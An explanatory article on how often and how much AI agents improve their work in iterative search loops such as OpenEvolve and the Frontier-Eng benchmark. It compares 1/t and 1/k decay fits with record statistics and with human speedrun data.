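# Diminishing returns when AI agents improve their work repeatedly: how often gains come, how large they are, and what the decline implies

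## What an improvement loop is and how its progress is recorded

An improvement loop is a cycle in which an AI agent proposes a change to a piece of work, a program scores the changed version, and the score informs the next proposal. The agent is usually a large language model with software that lets it edit files and run code. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used such a loop in 2023 to find new mathematical constructions, and its successor AlphaEvolve applied the method to whole programs in 2025. Engineers now run similar loops on graphics-chip code, factory schedules and robot controllers. Most of the gains tend to come early. How fast they shrink matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for another hundred attempts. It also bears on the older question of whether AI that works on AI could keep improving without levelling off.

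Automated search for better designs is older than language models. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a loop in which an agent runs experiments on how to train a model, some critics objected that he had rediscovered part of AutoML. AutoML is a family of methods, used for years by large AI companies, that also run many experiments to look for the best settings. Fortune (2026) pointed out that AutoML tends to choose its changes by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas an agent can read research papers and form a hypothesis about what to try. This difference makes it harder to develop a theory of diminishing returns for agents, because random variation is much easier to model than an agent that reads the results of its earlier attempts.

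### One turn of the loop

Einsia AI's *Frontier-Engineering Bench* (Frontier-Eng, 2026) is a set of 47 engineering tasks that all use the same loop. Each task has a context C, a valid starting solution x₀, and an evaluator E that the agent cannot edit.

One task is to charge a lithium-ion battery cell quickly without wearing it out. The context describes the problem and its limits on voltage and temperature. The starting solution is a cautious charging profile with four stages, each at a constant current. The evaluator is a battery simulator with fixed physics. It checks that the profile stays within the permitted bounds, simulates the charge, and combines charging time, wear, peak temperature and a voltage term into one score.

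In each iteration the agent receives the context and a record of earlier candidates with their results, and writes a new candidate xₜ, where t counts iterations from the start of the run. The evaluator runs the candidate and returns a flag v(xₜ), which is 1 for a valid candidate and 0 for one that crashes or breaks a hard limit, along with a score s(xₜ). Both go into the record. A profile that breaks the temperature limit earns nothing but still uses up an iteration, and so does code that fails to run. After a budget of B iterations, the result is

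s* = max { s(xₜ) : 0 ≤ t ≤ B and v(xₜ) = 1 },

the best valid score from any point in the run, whether or not the last candidate was any good. Since the starting solution is valid, the result can never be worse than the start.

The agent rarely sees the whole record of earlier attempts. A search framework selects which ones the model sees and builds on. *OpenEvolve*, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, has four parts: a database of past programs and their scores, a sampler that picks some of those programs for the next prompt, one or more language models that write the changes, and a pool of evaluators.

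The framework can make a large difference to a single run. On the battery task, the starting profile scores 71.3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running inside OpenEvolve, replaced it almost immediately with a more aggressive six-stage profile. The new profile could use more current at the start because a nearly empty cell is well below its voltage limit. That run ended at 120.8. Runs under another framework, ShinkaEvolve, used their budget to adjust when the cautious starting profile switches stages, and scored no higher than 87.6. Small adjustments worked better on some other tasks, so the battery result doesn't show which framework is better overall.

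### Reading a running-best curve

A run is usually recorded by plotting its running best, the highest valid score so far, against t. The curve is a staircase that rises when a candidate beats all earlier ones and stays flat otherwise. Here is an invented run of ten iterations on a task like the battery one.

| Iteration t | Score | Running best | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 70 | 70 | |
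| 1 | 90 | 90 | k = 1, +20 |
| 2 | 84 | 90 | |
| 3 | invalid | 90 | |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | k = 2, +10 |
| 5 | 97 | 100 | |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | |
| 7 | invalid | 100 | |
| 8 | 93 | 100 | |
| 9 | 107 | 107 | k = 3, +7 |
| 10 | 104 | 107 | |

An improvement is an iteration that raises the running best, and the kth improvement in a run has rank k. This run has three improvements, at iterations 1, 4 and 9. The tie at iteration 6 does not count, nor does the score of 84 at iteration 2, even though it is well above the starting score.

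The frequency of improvements is the chance that iteration t produces one. Estimating it takes many runs, because in a single run each iteration either raises the running best or does not. If 47 runs reach iteration 10 and five of them set a new best there, the frequency at t = 10 is 5/47, or about 11%. Magnitude is the size of an improvement, and it is recorded by the improvement's order in its run, k, rather than by iteration. The third improvement might come at iteration 9 in one run and at iteration 300 in another, but both are recorded under k = 3.

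Improvement sizes have to be rescaled before they can be averaged across tasks, because the tasks use different units. Frontier-Eng, for example, scores encryption code in megabits per second and a steel tower by its structural weight. The choice of scale affects how steep the decline looks. In the invented run, the three improvements make up 54%, 27% and 19% of the total gain, so the third is about a third as large as the first. Measured as percentages of the running best that each one replaced, they are 29%, 11% and 7%, which makes the third about a quarter as large as the first.

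In real runs, the staircase has much longer flat stretches. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026), a language model rewrote a program that helps a planner find an optimal sequence of actions, over 100 iterations in each of several problem domains. Most of the gain came within the first five iterations in every domain. Yet the best program appeared at iteration 50 or later in all but one domain, and at iteration 99 in a domain called Transport. A flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that a run will not improve further.

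Curves from different papers are hard to compare because researchers do not all count the same event. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran 15 models on eight tasks and counted "breakthroughs", meaning rises in the best score so far. However, their loop produces candidates in generations of ten, and they define a breakthrough by comparison with all previous generations, so two new records within one generation would count once. They also give invalid outputs a score of zero instead of flagging them separately.

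*SPLICE* (2026), a method for evolving language-model prompts, instead tracks the share of new candidate prompts that beat their parent, meaning the earlier prompt each was derived from. In one run on a sentiment-classification dataset, that share was 11 out of 12 at step 2, at most 3 out of 12 from step 3 on, and zero in most steps after step 6. A candidate can beat a weak parent without coming near the running best, so this share is always at least as high as the frequency of improvements. The steep fall suggests that even this easier kind of success quickly became rare, at least in that run.

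### Power laws and exponential decay

"Diminishing returns" covers declines of very different severity. A power law has the form y = c·x^(−p). Multiplying x by a given factor divides y by a fixed factor, wherever on the curve one starts. With p = 1, doubling x halves y, whether x goes from 1 to 2 or from 250 to 500. Exponential decay has the form y = c·rˣ, with r between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to x multiplies y by r, so y halves each time x increases by a fixed amount. A power law plots as a straight line of slope −p when both axes are logarithmic, while exponential decay plots as a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic.

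Suppose an improvement is certain at iteration 1 and has a one-in-ten chance at iteration 10. A curve of either kind can pass through both points:

| Iteration | Power law, 1/t | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00000000001 |
| 500 | 0.002 | below 10⁻⁵⁵ |

Over the first ten iterations the two curves stay within a factor of two of each other, and a small set of noisy runs could easily fit both. Under the power law, a run produces on average about 2.3 more improvements between iterations 11 and 100, and about 2.3 again between 101 and 1,000. Under the exponential curve, it produces on average only about a third of one improvement after iteration 10, however long it continues. An exponential decline therefore gives a natural place to stop. A power law doesn't, because improvements keep coming, although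 each batch takes ten times as many iterations as the one before. These figures count improvements but don't measure their size, which may also be shrinking.

### Three loops that share the name self-improvement

In the battery task, the agent improves the charging profile without changing itself. People often call such loops self-improvement, the same term they use for loops that alter the agent. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) distinguish three cases that they find "often lumped together": more search within a fixed setup, rewriting the scaffold, and retraining the model.

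*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the difference exact by representing an agent as a pair (θ, Σ). θ is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Σ is the scaffold, which is the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model.

**Improving the work** changes neither θ nor Σ. The record of earlier attempts grows during the run and influences what the agent writes next, but it is working state that the agent normally discards when the task ends. After a hundred iterations on the battery, the agent would be no better at an unrelated task. Ren and colleagues reserve "self-improvement" for lasting changes to θ or Σ, so this kind of loop does not meet their definition.

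**Improving the scaffold** changes Σ and leaves θ alone. The battery agent might write into its own prompt that it should redesign a profile before fine-tuning it, and keep that instruction for later tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds to check patches it could not check before. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) covers these systems, using "harness", another common name for the scaffold. Changing the scaffold is the only option for people who reach a model through a company's interface and cannot change its weights. But *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) notes that a capability that exists only in the scaffold disappears whenever the scaffold is not loaded.

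**Retraining the model** changes θ. Someone could train the model on transcripts of successful battery runs so that it writes better profiles on the first attempt, without being given a record. Ren and colleagues describe this route as slower and more expensive than changing the scaffold, but more stable, with effects across many tasks.

An agent is improving itself only if the thing it improves becomes part of the agent that makes the next proposal. Karpathy's autoresearch works on the training of an AI model, but that model is not the agent running the experiments, so the agent is improving a piece of work. Zhang and colleagues had models evolve prompts, which are part of a scaffold. But those prompts went to a separate model with fixed weights, and the instructions of the model writing them did not change, so the prompts were also a piece of work.

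Iteration counts are not comparable across loops either, because two curves over 100 iterations can represent very different amounts of work. Scoring one battery profile takes one simulation. Scoring one change to a scaffold means running the altered agent on a set of tasks, each of which may be a full run of its own. Scoring a retrained model also requires training it.

The two decay laws that Einsia AI reported come from loops that improve the work. In these loops, the frequency of gains fell roughly as 1/t and their size roughly as 1/k. A single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the candidates inside OpenEvolve, and its weights did not change from iteration 1 to iteration 500.

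## The measurement: improvements became rarer and smaller over 500 iterations

Einsia AI derived both laws from runs of 500 iterations on each of the 47 Frontier-Eng tasks, logging every iteration that beat the best result so far. Every run improved at least once, and the median run improved seven times. If the average was close to the median, the 23,500 iterations produced about 330 improvements, or about one in every 70.

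Most of the improvements came within the first 30 or so iterations, and the rest were spread thinly out to iteration 500. Einsia AI pooled the 47 runs into one histogram of improvements by iteration and fitted a curve proportional to 1/t, where t is the iteration number. The curve accounts for 84% of the variation in the counts (R² = 0.84). This fit is consistent with most improvements coming early. If the chance of an improvement at iteration t is exactly 1/t, a run of 500 iterations should contain 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500 ≈ 6.8 improvements, about four of them in the first 30 iterations. Purely random candidates would also produce a 1/t decline, so we can't tell from the curve alone whether the agent learned anything from its earlier attempts.

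To measure how the size of improvements changed, Einsia AI took the median rescaled size of the kth improvement across all runs that had one. A curve proportional to 1/k fitted these medians with an R² of 0.83. On that curve, the seventh improvement is about a seventh as large as the first. The first improvement was typically a large structural rewrite, and later ones refined it.

If both laws held exactly, iteration t would have a 1/t chance of producing an improvement, and the kth improvement would be 1/k as large as the first. The table below shows how a typical run would unfold in that case.

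| Iteration | Chance of an improvement | Expected improvements so far | Share of the 500-iteration gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 39% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.9 | 71% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 4.0 | 81% |
| 100 | 1% | 5.2 | 90% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 6.8 | 100% |

Einsia AI calls the combination a "double squeeze" that drives marginal returns near zero after about 50 to 100 iterations. This is fair for a single iteration, since at iteration 100 the agent has a one-in-a-hundred chance of an improvement about a sixth as large as its first. But the same two laws imply that the remaining 400 iterations would together add about a tenth of the total gain. That may be well worth having if each evaluation is a one-second simulation, but not if each takes a day.

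### How the fits were made

The benchmark's developers fixed the slope of both curves at −1 and let only their height vary. The R² values therefore show that a slope of −1 is compatible with the data, but not that it fits better than −0.8 or −1.2. These slopes predict similar results within 500 iterations but very different ones beyond that. If a run has seven improvements in its first 500 iterations, extending it to 50,000 would add about 14 more with a slope of −0.8, about five with −1, and only one or two with −1.2.

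Data are also scarce late in the runs, where these slopes diverge most. A 1/t decline predicts only about 33 improvements between iterations 251 and 500 in all 47 runs combined. Improvements still occurred that late, which rules out a single fast exponential decline like the one in the earlier comparison table. Estimating the slope precisely would require many more late improvements.

Pooling the tasks creates another ambiguity. Improvements might become exponentially rarer on every task, over about ten iterations on some and a hundred or a thousand on others. The quick tasks would then supply most of the early improvements in the pooled histogram, and the slow tasks most of the late ones. If the tasks' time scales were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the pooled counts would fall roughly as 1/t even though no single task followed that law. For someone watching one run, a long stretch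 without improvement would then suggest that further gains on that task were unlikely. Under a true 1/t law, the chance of another improvement would depend only on the iteration number. Separating the two cases would take many runs of the same task, and the experiment seems to have had one run per task.

Luck also affects the results when each task gets only one run. When the developers reran GPT-5.4 on all 47 tasks, its average rank among nine models moved from 5.68 to 3.54.

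The size law also depends on how the improvements were rescaled, since gains varied widely between tasks. In runs of 100 iterations, GPT-OSS-120B raised the score for placing pressure sensors on a car from 0.9617 to 0.9625. On another task, it made a simulated four-legged robot walk about 15 times as fast. The developers describe the improvement sizes as "normalized", but neither the graph's caption nor the surrounding text gives the formula. If they divided each improvement by the first one in its run, every run would have a value of 1 at k = 1. If they divided by the run's total gain, a run with many improvements would have smaller values throughout.

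Dividing each improvement by its run's total gain can produce a decline where none exists, because runs with few improvements drop out at high k. In an invented example, 13 runs have 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 13 improvements, and all the improvements within a run are equally large. The median share of total gain is 1/7 at k = 1. At k = 7, only the runs with seven or more improvements are left, and the median is 1/10. This is a 30% fall, compared with 86% under a 1/k law, so the effect could make a real decline look steeper but couldn't produce all of it.

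Dropout can also make the decline look gentler. When one rewrite captures nearly all the available gain on a task, the run may have only two or three improvements. It then contributes a very large first improvement to the curve but nothing at high k, where its later improvements would have been tiny. The median run has seven improvements, so at most 23 of the 47 runs contribute anything beyond k = 7.

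### Two models under three frameworks

In a separate set of runs on the 47 tasks, the developers ran GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Opus 4.6 with each of three search frameworks. One of them, OpenEvolve, keeps an archive and several populations of programs, called islands. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) classifies its search as similar to MAP-Elites, which stores the best program of each kind as well as the best overall. The archive might hold both the best short program and the best long one, so a prompt can include a mediocre program that works in an unusual way. In Frontier-Eng, OpenEvolve tended to produce large rewrites.

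The Japanese company Sakana AI designed ShinkaEvolve to need far fewer attempts. It samples which earlier programs to build on and rejects candidates that are too similar to existing ones. It can also divide requests among several language models according to how well each has done, but this has no effect when only one model writes the candidates. Sakana AI reports on its *ShinkaEvolve* page that 75 generations were enough to design a three-stage agent for competition mathematics.

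The third framework, ABMCTS (adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search), arranges attempts as a tree. At each step it chooses between starting a new branch and refining an existing attempt. Frontier-Eng found it the most conservative of the three, with results that depended heavily on which candidates it accepted early.

Each figure below is a median across tasks. The position of the last improvement and the length of the longest flat stretch are given as fractions of the run.

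| Model and framework | Gain over starting score | Share of gain in first quarter | Improvements | Last improvement | Longest flat stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, ABMCTS | 61.6% | 0.89 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Opus 4.6, OpenEvolve | 73.3% | 0.97 | 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Opus 4.6, ShinkaEvolve | 72.9% | 0.95 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ABMCTS | 50.4% | 0.99 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OpenEvolve | 58.9% | 0.99 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
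| GPT-OSS-120B, ShinkaEvolve | 68.3% | 0.89 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

*SpecEvo* (2026), a method for cutting the cost of such searches, also uses the flat-stretch measure. Its "stagnation rate" is the longest stretch without a new best divided by the length of the run. The stretches before the first new best and after the last one count too.

The timing in the table agrees well with a 1/t decline. If the chance of an improvement at iteration t is 1/t, the chance that a run of 100 iterations has none in its second half is 50/51 × 51/52 × … × 99/100, which equals 50/100. The last improvement should therefore fall in the second half of the run about half the time, so its median position should be about 0.5. The six medians range from 0.30 to 0.70 and average 0.52.

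The sizes of the improvements fit the laws less well. If both laws held exactly, the first quarter of a run would contribute about 90% of its gain. The share is 89% in two of the six combinations, but between 95% and 99% in the other four. It is 99% for GPT-OSS-120B under OpenEvolve, the combination the two laws come from. The median run of that combination still found its last improvement about halfway through, so the later improvements must have been very small. Either sizes in a typical run fall faster than 1/k, or the rescaling and the dropout of short runs made the fitted decline look slower than it was.

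The framework affected the two models differently. The developers conclude that GPT-OSS-120B improved more persistently late in its runs than Opus, with shorter stretches without improvement under both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Their figures support this for ShinkaEvolve. Under OpenEvolve, GPT-OSS-120B had slightly more improvements than Opus, but its last one came earlier and its longest stretch without improvement was longer.

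One task shows that the framework can change the size of improvements as well as their timing. The agent had to write a memory allocator, the part of a program that hands out and reclaims blocks of memory, starting from a simple version that scored 28. Opus replaced the whole design in one step and ended at 97 under both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. GPT-OSS-120B could not manage such a large rewrite. Under OpenEvolve its attempts were buggy or too simple, and it stopped at 53. Under ShinkaEvolve it reached 86 by adding one feature at a time, first a header for each block, then the merging of neighbouring free blocks, then separate lists for blocks of different sizes. So a curve of improvement size against k partly reflects how much a model can successfully change in one attempt.

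### Results with other models

No one seems to have published the same two fits for a newer model, or with the slope left free. Several later studies do record when improvements occur, and they cover many more models and frameworks.

Pelleriti and colleagues collected 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using five models and four frameworks on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. They describe the usual pattern as "jackpot-then-flat". The median run reached its best score after 75% of its iterations in mathematics and 49% in programming. They also traced each winning program back through its parents to the starting program. The median chain had only six steps in mathematics and four in programming. Most other iterations went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result.

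Some of that effort was repetition, since about 30% of the lines of code that the agents added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the run. The agents also adjusted numerical settings more often than they made any other kind of change, although edits that changed a program's structure, made it more efficient or brought in an outside software library were more likely to raise the score. This suggests that a better search could slow the decline somewhat, but agents may turn to adjusting numbers only after they have used up their better structural ideas, which would weaken this evidence.

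Models also differ in how often they find improvements. Across 15 models, Zhang and colleagues found that how often a model made breakthroughs explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as how good its answers were without search. Successful runs made frequent small improvements, while runs with rare large improvements followed by long plateaus tended to do worse. In Frontier-Eng, however, GPT-OSS-120B made more improvements than Opus under OpenEvolve but gained less. The two findings can both be right if a bold first rewrite works better on some tasks and steady refinement on others, as the battery and memory tasks suggest.

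The choice of OpenEvolve also matters. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) found that OpenEvolve-style search did not consistently beat simpler methods across models and mathematical tasks. It also reports that models differed greatly before any change to the search method. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of GPT-OSS-120B, already did well enough on one of these tasks to leave little room for visible improvement. A model that starts close to the best attainable score will have a different improvement curve from one that starts far below it, even if both search equally well.

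The suggested limit of 50 to 100 iterations does not hold everywhere either. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search strategies with GPT-5 mini, with 40 runs of 200 iterations per strategy on each task. For three computer-systems tasks, they calculated which combination of number of runs and iterations per run gave the highest expected score. The best length was more than 130 iterations in six of the nine task-strategy pairs. The shortest genuine case was 60 iterations, for the EvoX strategy on a task about scheduling requests to language models. On the same task, the best length for OpenEvolve was 171. These figures show when gains ended for the best of many runs, but not how large the last gains were.

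Stronger agents with much larger budgets also go through periods of little improvement. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports four three-day runs using Claude and OpenAI's Codex as agents. In three of the four, the agent used most of its budget on small changes that brought little or no gain. Gains seemed to depend on the agent having a real scientific insight, which extra time did not reliably bring. Four runs are too few to fit a curve, but they make it unlikely that the long flat stretches in Frontier-Eng are due only to a weakness of GPT-OSS-120B.

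*EdgeBench* (2026) gives a competing description of the decline. It tracks five models' average scores across 134 tasks over 12 hours, and an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time closely fits each model's average. Because the curve is fitted to scores rather than to the frequency or size of improvements, it does not directly test either law. The fit improves as more tasks are averaged, so a smooth curve for the whole benchmark can coexist with irregular progress on every task in it.

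### Earlier evidence from human records

Researchers had already found a decline close to 1/k in human competition. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied speedruns, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. Their data covered 1,731 world records in 25 categories, each with at least 50 records. They modelled the size of each improvement as

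log log (Rₖ / Rₖ₊₁) = α + β log k + ε,

where Rₖ is the kth record time in a category, α and β can differ from one category to another, and ε is random variation. For small improvements, log (Rₖ / Rₖ₊₁) is close to the percentage by which the new record beats the old one. The equation therefore describes a power law in which that percentage changes with k as k to the power β.

Erdil and Sevilla estimated β from the data instead of fixing it. The average was −0.93 (95% confidence interval −1.01 to −0.86) using the first 50 records in each category, and −1.30 (−1.51 to −1.08) using only the first ten. The intervals do not overlap, so the estimated slope depended on how much of each sequence they used. A typical Frontier-Eng run has only seven improvements, and the first few may be a poor guide to the slope over a longer run.

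In this model, record times approach a limit above zero if the slope β is less than −1, and otherwise have no such limit. The interval for the speedruns' slope includes values on both sides of −1. Frontier-Eng fixes the slope of its size curve at exactly −1, so its fit cannot show whether a slope above or below −1 would describe the data better.

The power law had some value for forecasting. Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and used it to predict the sizes of the 1,481 improvements that followed. The average absolute error was 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.77 for a forecast that the record would never improve. On a measure that gives more weight to large errors, the advantage was much smaller, 3.20% against 3.33%, because every method failed to predict a few very large improvements, but it was still statistically significant. The model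 also did slightly better than an average of recent improvements, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

They then applied the method to machine-learning benchmarks, using 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. The estimated slope was shallower, at −0.57. When they held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks, the power law predicted it with an error of 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement. But a model with exponential decline had an error of 17.3%, and Erdil and Sevilla concluded that they could not tell from their data which form was right. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, and the two curves are hard to tell apart over such a short range.

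Individual improvements varied widely around the trend. In both speedruns and machine learning, the range expected to contain 95% of improvements at a given k spanned a factor of about 50. About 2% of predictions were wrong by a factor of seven or more. The Frontier-Eng size curve shows only medians, so it does not show this kind of variation. Even if the median falls smoothly as 1/k, an occasional late improvement can be larger than any in the preceding hundred iterations.

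The frequency of human records follows 1/t less closely. Under a 1/t decline, each gap between records should be about 2.7 times as long as the one before. In both datasets, Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps stayed roughly constant or grew slowly. But they measured the gaps in calendar time, and a popular game may attract more attempts each month, which would shorten them.

Counting attempts removes that complication. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, analysed 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconducting materials, data-science competitions, Formula 1 and machine-learning benchmarks. In all nine, the number of records grew faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts, but slower than linearly. People therefore also found records harder to break over time, but their success rate fell more slowly than 1/t, which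 would have produced logarithmic growth.

Access to the leading solution seems to explain part of the difference. Yin and Wang studied data-science competitions where contestants could not see one another's work. They found that the current record holder's chance of setting another record stayed nearly constant over long stretches, while everyone else's fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of attempts so far. In a series of programming competitions, contestants set about 2.3 times as many records when everyone could see the leading solution as they did in equally long periods when solutions were hidden.

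The reported frequency of improvements for GPT-OSS-120B fell like that of the contestants who could not see the leader, even though OpenEvolve can put the best program so far into the agent's prompt, which seems to put the agent in the record holder's position. Either the model benefited less from the best program than people do, or the slope would have been shallower than −1 if it had been estimated freely.

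## Why improvements become rarer and smaller: the mathematics of records

A 1/t decline also appears when someone draws numbers at random and notes each new highest one. The record model assumes that every candidate in a run is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution of scores. The five-hundredth candidate is then no better on average than the first, and the running best rises only because a longer series of draws contains more lucky ones. The model is useful as a baseline because it leaves out learning. Sabhapandit (2019), in *Extremes and Records*, calls it a "null model" against which to compare other processes. If an agent learns during a run, its improvements should depart from the model's predictions in some way.

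### The chance of a new record

A record is a draw that beats every earlier one, and the first draw counts as a record because no draw came before it. *Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory* (2011) traces the theory of records to work by Chandler in 1952 and Rényi in 1962, and recommends a 1978 article by Glick as an overview.

The main result follows from symmetry. After three draws, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, since they all come from the same distribution and none influences the others. The third draw is therefore a record with probability 1/3. The same argument works for any number of draws:

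P(record at draw t) = 1/t.

The timing of records depends only on the order of the scores, so the shape of the distribution has no effect on it. Taking the logarithm of every score would leave the records at the same iterations. The distribution only has to be continuous, so that two draws never tie. The physicist Krug stresses in *Records in a changing world* that this holds for the timing of records but not for their values.

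Adding up the chances gives the expected number of records in T draws:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T ≈ ln T + 0.577.

Records at different iterations are also independent events. If the tenth draw is a record, the eleventh still has a 1/11 chance of being one. This is because one of the first ten draws had to be the highest, and knowing that it was the tenth gives no information about how high it was.

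Independence also lets us calculate the spread in the number of records and the waits between them. The number of records in 500 draws has a mean of 6.8, a median of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.3. The chance of no record between draw t and a later draw n is t/n, so a run that has reached iteration 100 has an even chance of no improvement by iteration 200 and a one-in-five chance of none by iteration 500. The average wait for the next record is infinite, because a few extremely long waits outweigh all the others. Krug points out that the previous record came, on average, about halfway between the start and the latest record.

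The length of the longest flat stretch can be found from a link between records and random permutations. Sabhapandit shows that the number of records has the same distribution as the number of cycles in a random permutation. For example, if 500 people each pick a name from a hat that includes their own, and give a gift to the person they picked, the gifts form closed rings, which are the cycles. The number of rings has the same distribution as the number of records in 500 random draws, and the ring sizes have the same distribution as the lengths of time for which each record stands.

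On average there are 1/j rings of exactly j people. At most one ring can contain more than half of the group of 500. So for a share x of at least one half, the chance that some ring contains more than that share of the group is the sum of 1/j from j = 500x to 500, which is about ln(1/x). This equals one half when x = e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. In the record model, the longest flat stretch therefore takes up more than 61% of the run about half the time.

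### The predictions beside the measurements

The predictions below, like the other numerical predictions from the record model that follow, are this text's own calculation. Einsia AI supplied the measurements.

| Quantity | Record model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements in 500 iterations | mean 6.8, median 7 | median 7 |
| Improvements in the first 30 of those iterations | 4.0 of the 6.8 | most of them |
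| Improvements in 100 iterations | mean 5.2, median 5 | medians from 3 to 6 |
| Longest flat stretch, as a share of the run | median 0.61 | medians from 0.45 to 0.72 |

The last two rows use the six combinations of model and search framework. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) does not give the length of those runs, so the table assumes 100 iterations, the length used in its comparison of nine models. Runs of 50 iterations would lower the predicted mean to 4.5, and runs of 200 would raise it to 5.9. The longest flat stretch is measured as a share of the run, so it hardly depends on this assumption. The six measured medians average 0.59.

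Real runs differ from the model in two ways, but neither changes these counts much. First, they begin from a valid solution that the agent did not write. If that solution is far worse than anything the agent produces, the first valid candidate always beats it, and the prediction of 6.8 improvements in 500 iterations still holds. If it is as good as a typical candidate, it acts as an extra draw at the beginning, and the expected number falls to 5.8.

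The other difference is that some candidates are invalid. If each candidate is valid with probability p, the chance of an improvement at iteration t becomes

[1 − (1 − p)^t] / t.

If half of the candidates are invalid, the chance of an improvement at iteration 1 is 50% instead of 100%, but by iteration 10 it is within 0.1% of 1/t. A failed candidate wastes an iteration, but it also means the next valid candidate has fewer earlier results to beat, and the two effects almost cancel. Over 500 iterations, the expected number of improvements falls only from 6.8 to 6.1.

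On some tasks, however, the starting solution was unlike a typical draw. In one task from the nine-model comparison, the models write a program that predicts one kind of measurement on a cell from another. Seven of the nine models still had the starting score of 0.5467 after 100 iterations. If the starting solution had been a typical draw, each model would have had a 1-in-101 chance of finding nothing better.

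Einsia AI suggests on the benchmark's website that the 1/t fit reflects a "universal diminishing-return structure across engineering domains". The record model explains the universality without reference to engineering, since lottery numbers would produce the same curve. If candidates don't get better during a run, the rate of new bests falls as 1/t whether the task is a battery, a truss or a schedule, so agreement across 47 varied tasks is weak evidence about engineering.

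### Why the match does not show that agents draw at random

The agents in these runs clearly used their earlier attempts. GPT-OSS-120B built its best memory allocator feature by feature, starting each version from the one before. On a task about stock levels in a supply network, *Frontier-Eng* describes runs that spent dozens of steps modifying the original rule before arriving at logic similar to that of the strongest early rewrite. Independent draws would not show this progression, which raises the question of how a process that builds on earlier attempts could produce the same number of improvements as independent draws.

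Part of the answer is that a modest amount of learning barely changes the count. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, reviews a model in which the distribution keeps its shape but its average rises by a constant amount c at every draw. The chance of a record then stops falling and settles at a fixed level. For scores with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with an exponential upper tail, the chance at draw t is

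P(t) = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−ct)),

where c is in units of the distribution's scale (one standard deviation is 1.28 of these units). The table applies this formula to a run of 500. The last row covers a random walk, where each candidate's score equals the previous candidate's plus a random change that is equally likely to be up or down.

| How the scores behave | Expected records in 500 | Chance of a record at draw 500 |
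|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, no trend | 6.8 | 0.2% |
| Average rises 0.4 standard deviations over the run | 7.0 | 0.25% |
| Average rises 4 standard deviations over the run | 10.1 | 1.0% |
| Random walk | about 25 | 2.5% |

If the typical candidate improved by 0.4 standard deviations, that would be real learning, but it would add only a quarter of an improvement per run. Einsia AI's data could not reveal it, because with 47 runs, chance alone moves the average count by about a third of an improvement in either direction. A rise of four standard deviations would be visible, because the second half of the runs would contain about 120 improvements in total instead of the 33 that a 1/t decline predicts. The data are therefore evidence against fast, steady improvement in the typical candidate, at least for GPT-OSS-120B in OpenEvolve.

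Copying can raise or lower the number of improvements. A candidate that makes small changes to the best program is more likely to beat it than a fresh attempt, which is why the random walk sets so many records. An exact copy can only tie, which wastes an iteration. Repetition is common in these loops, as shown by the 30% of added lines that merely restored deleted ones. Different programs can also get the same score. On one inventory task in *Frontier-Eng*, seven of the nine models finished with the same score, 0.6606, so many of their candidates probably reached a shared plateau. An agent could gain some improvements by building on its best program, lose about as many by repeating itself, and end up with a count near seven.

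Athletes break Olympic records much more often than they would if the chance of a record fell as 1/t. Krug describes how Yang tried to explain this with a model that kept the distribution of ability fixed but let the number of contenders grow. If that number grows by a factor a between Games, the chance of a record settles at (a − 1)/a instead of falling to zero. Yang estimated growth of about 8% every four years, which gives a long-run chance of about 7% per Games, and concluded that this was too low to match the actual records. Ballerini and Resnick then tried a model in which the athletes themselves improve. Similarly, an improvement loop can produce more candidates per iteration or better candidates. Counting improvements by iteration would not separate these two changes, so it is safer to count by individual candidate.

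Anyone with the complete logs could test the record model by shuffling the 500 scores from one run, counting the records, and repeating this a thousand times. If the order of the candidates carries no information, the real run should contain about as many records as a typical shuffled one. If later candidates benefit from earlier ones, the real run should usually contain more. The test doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores, and it treats ties the same way in the real and shuffled runs.

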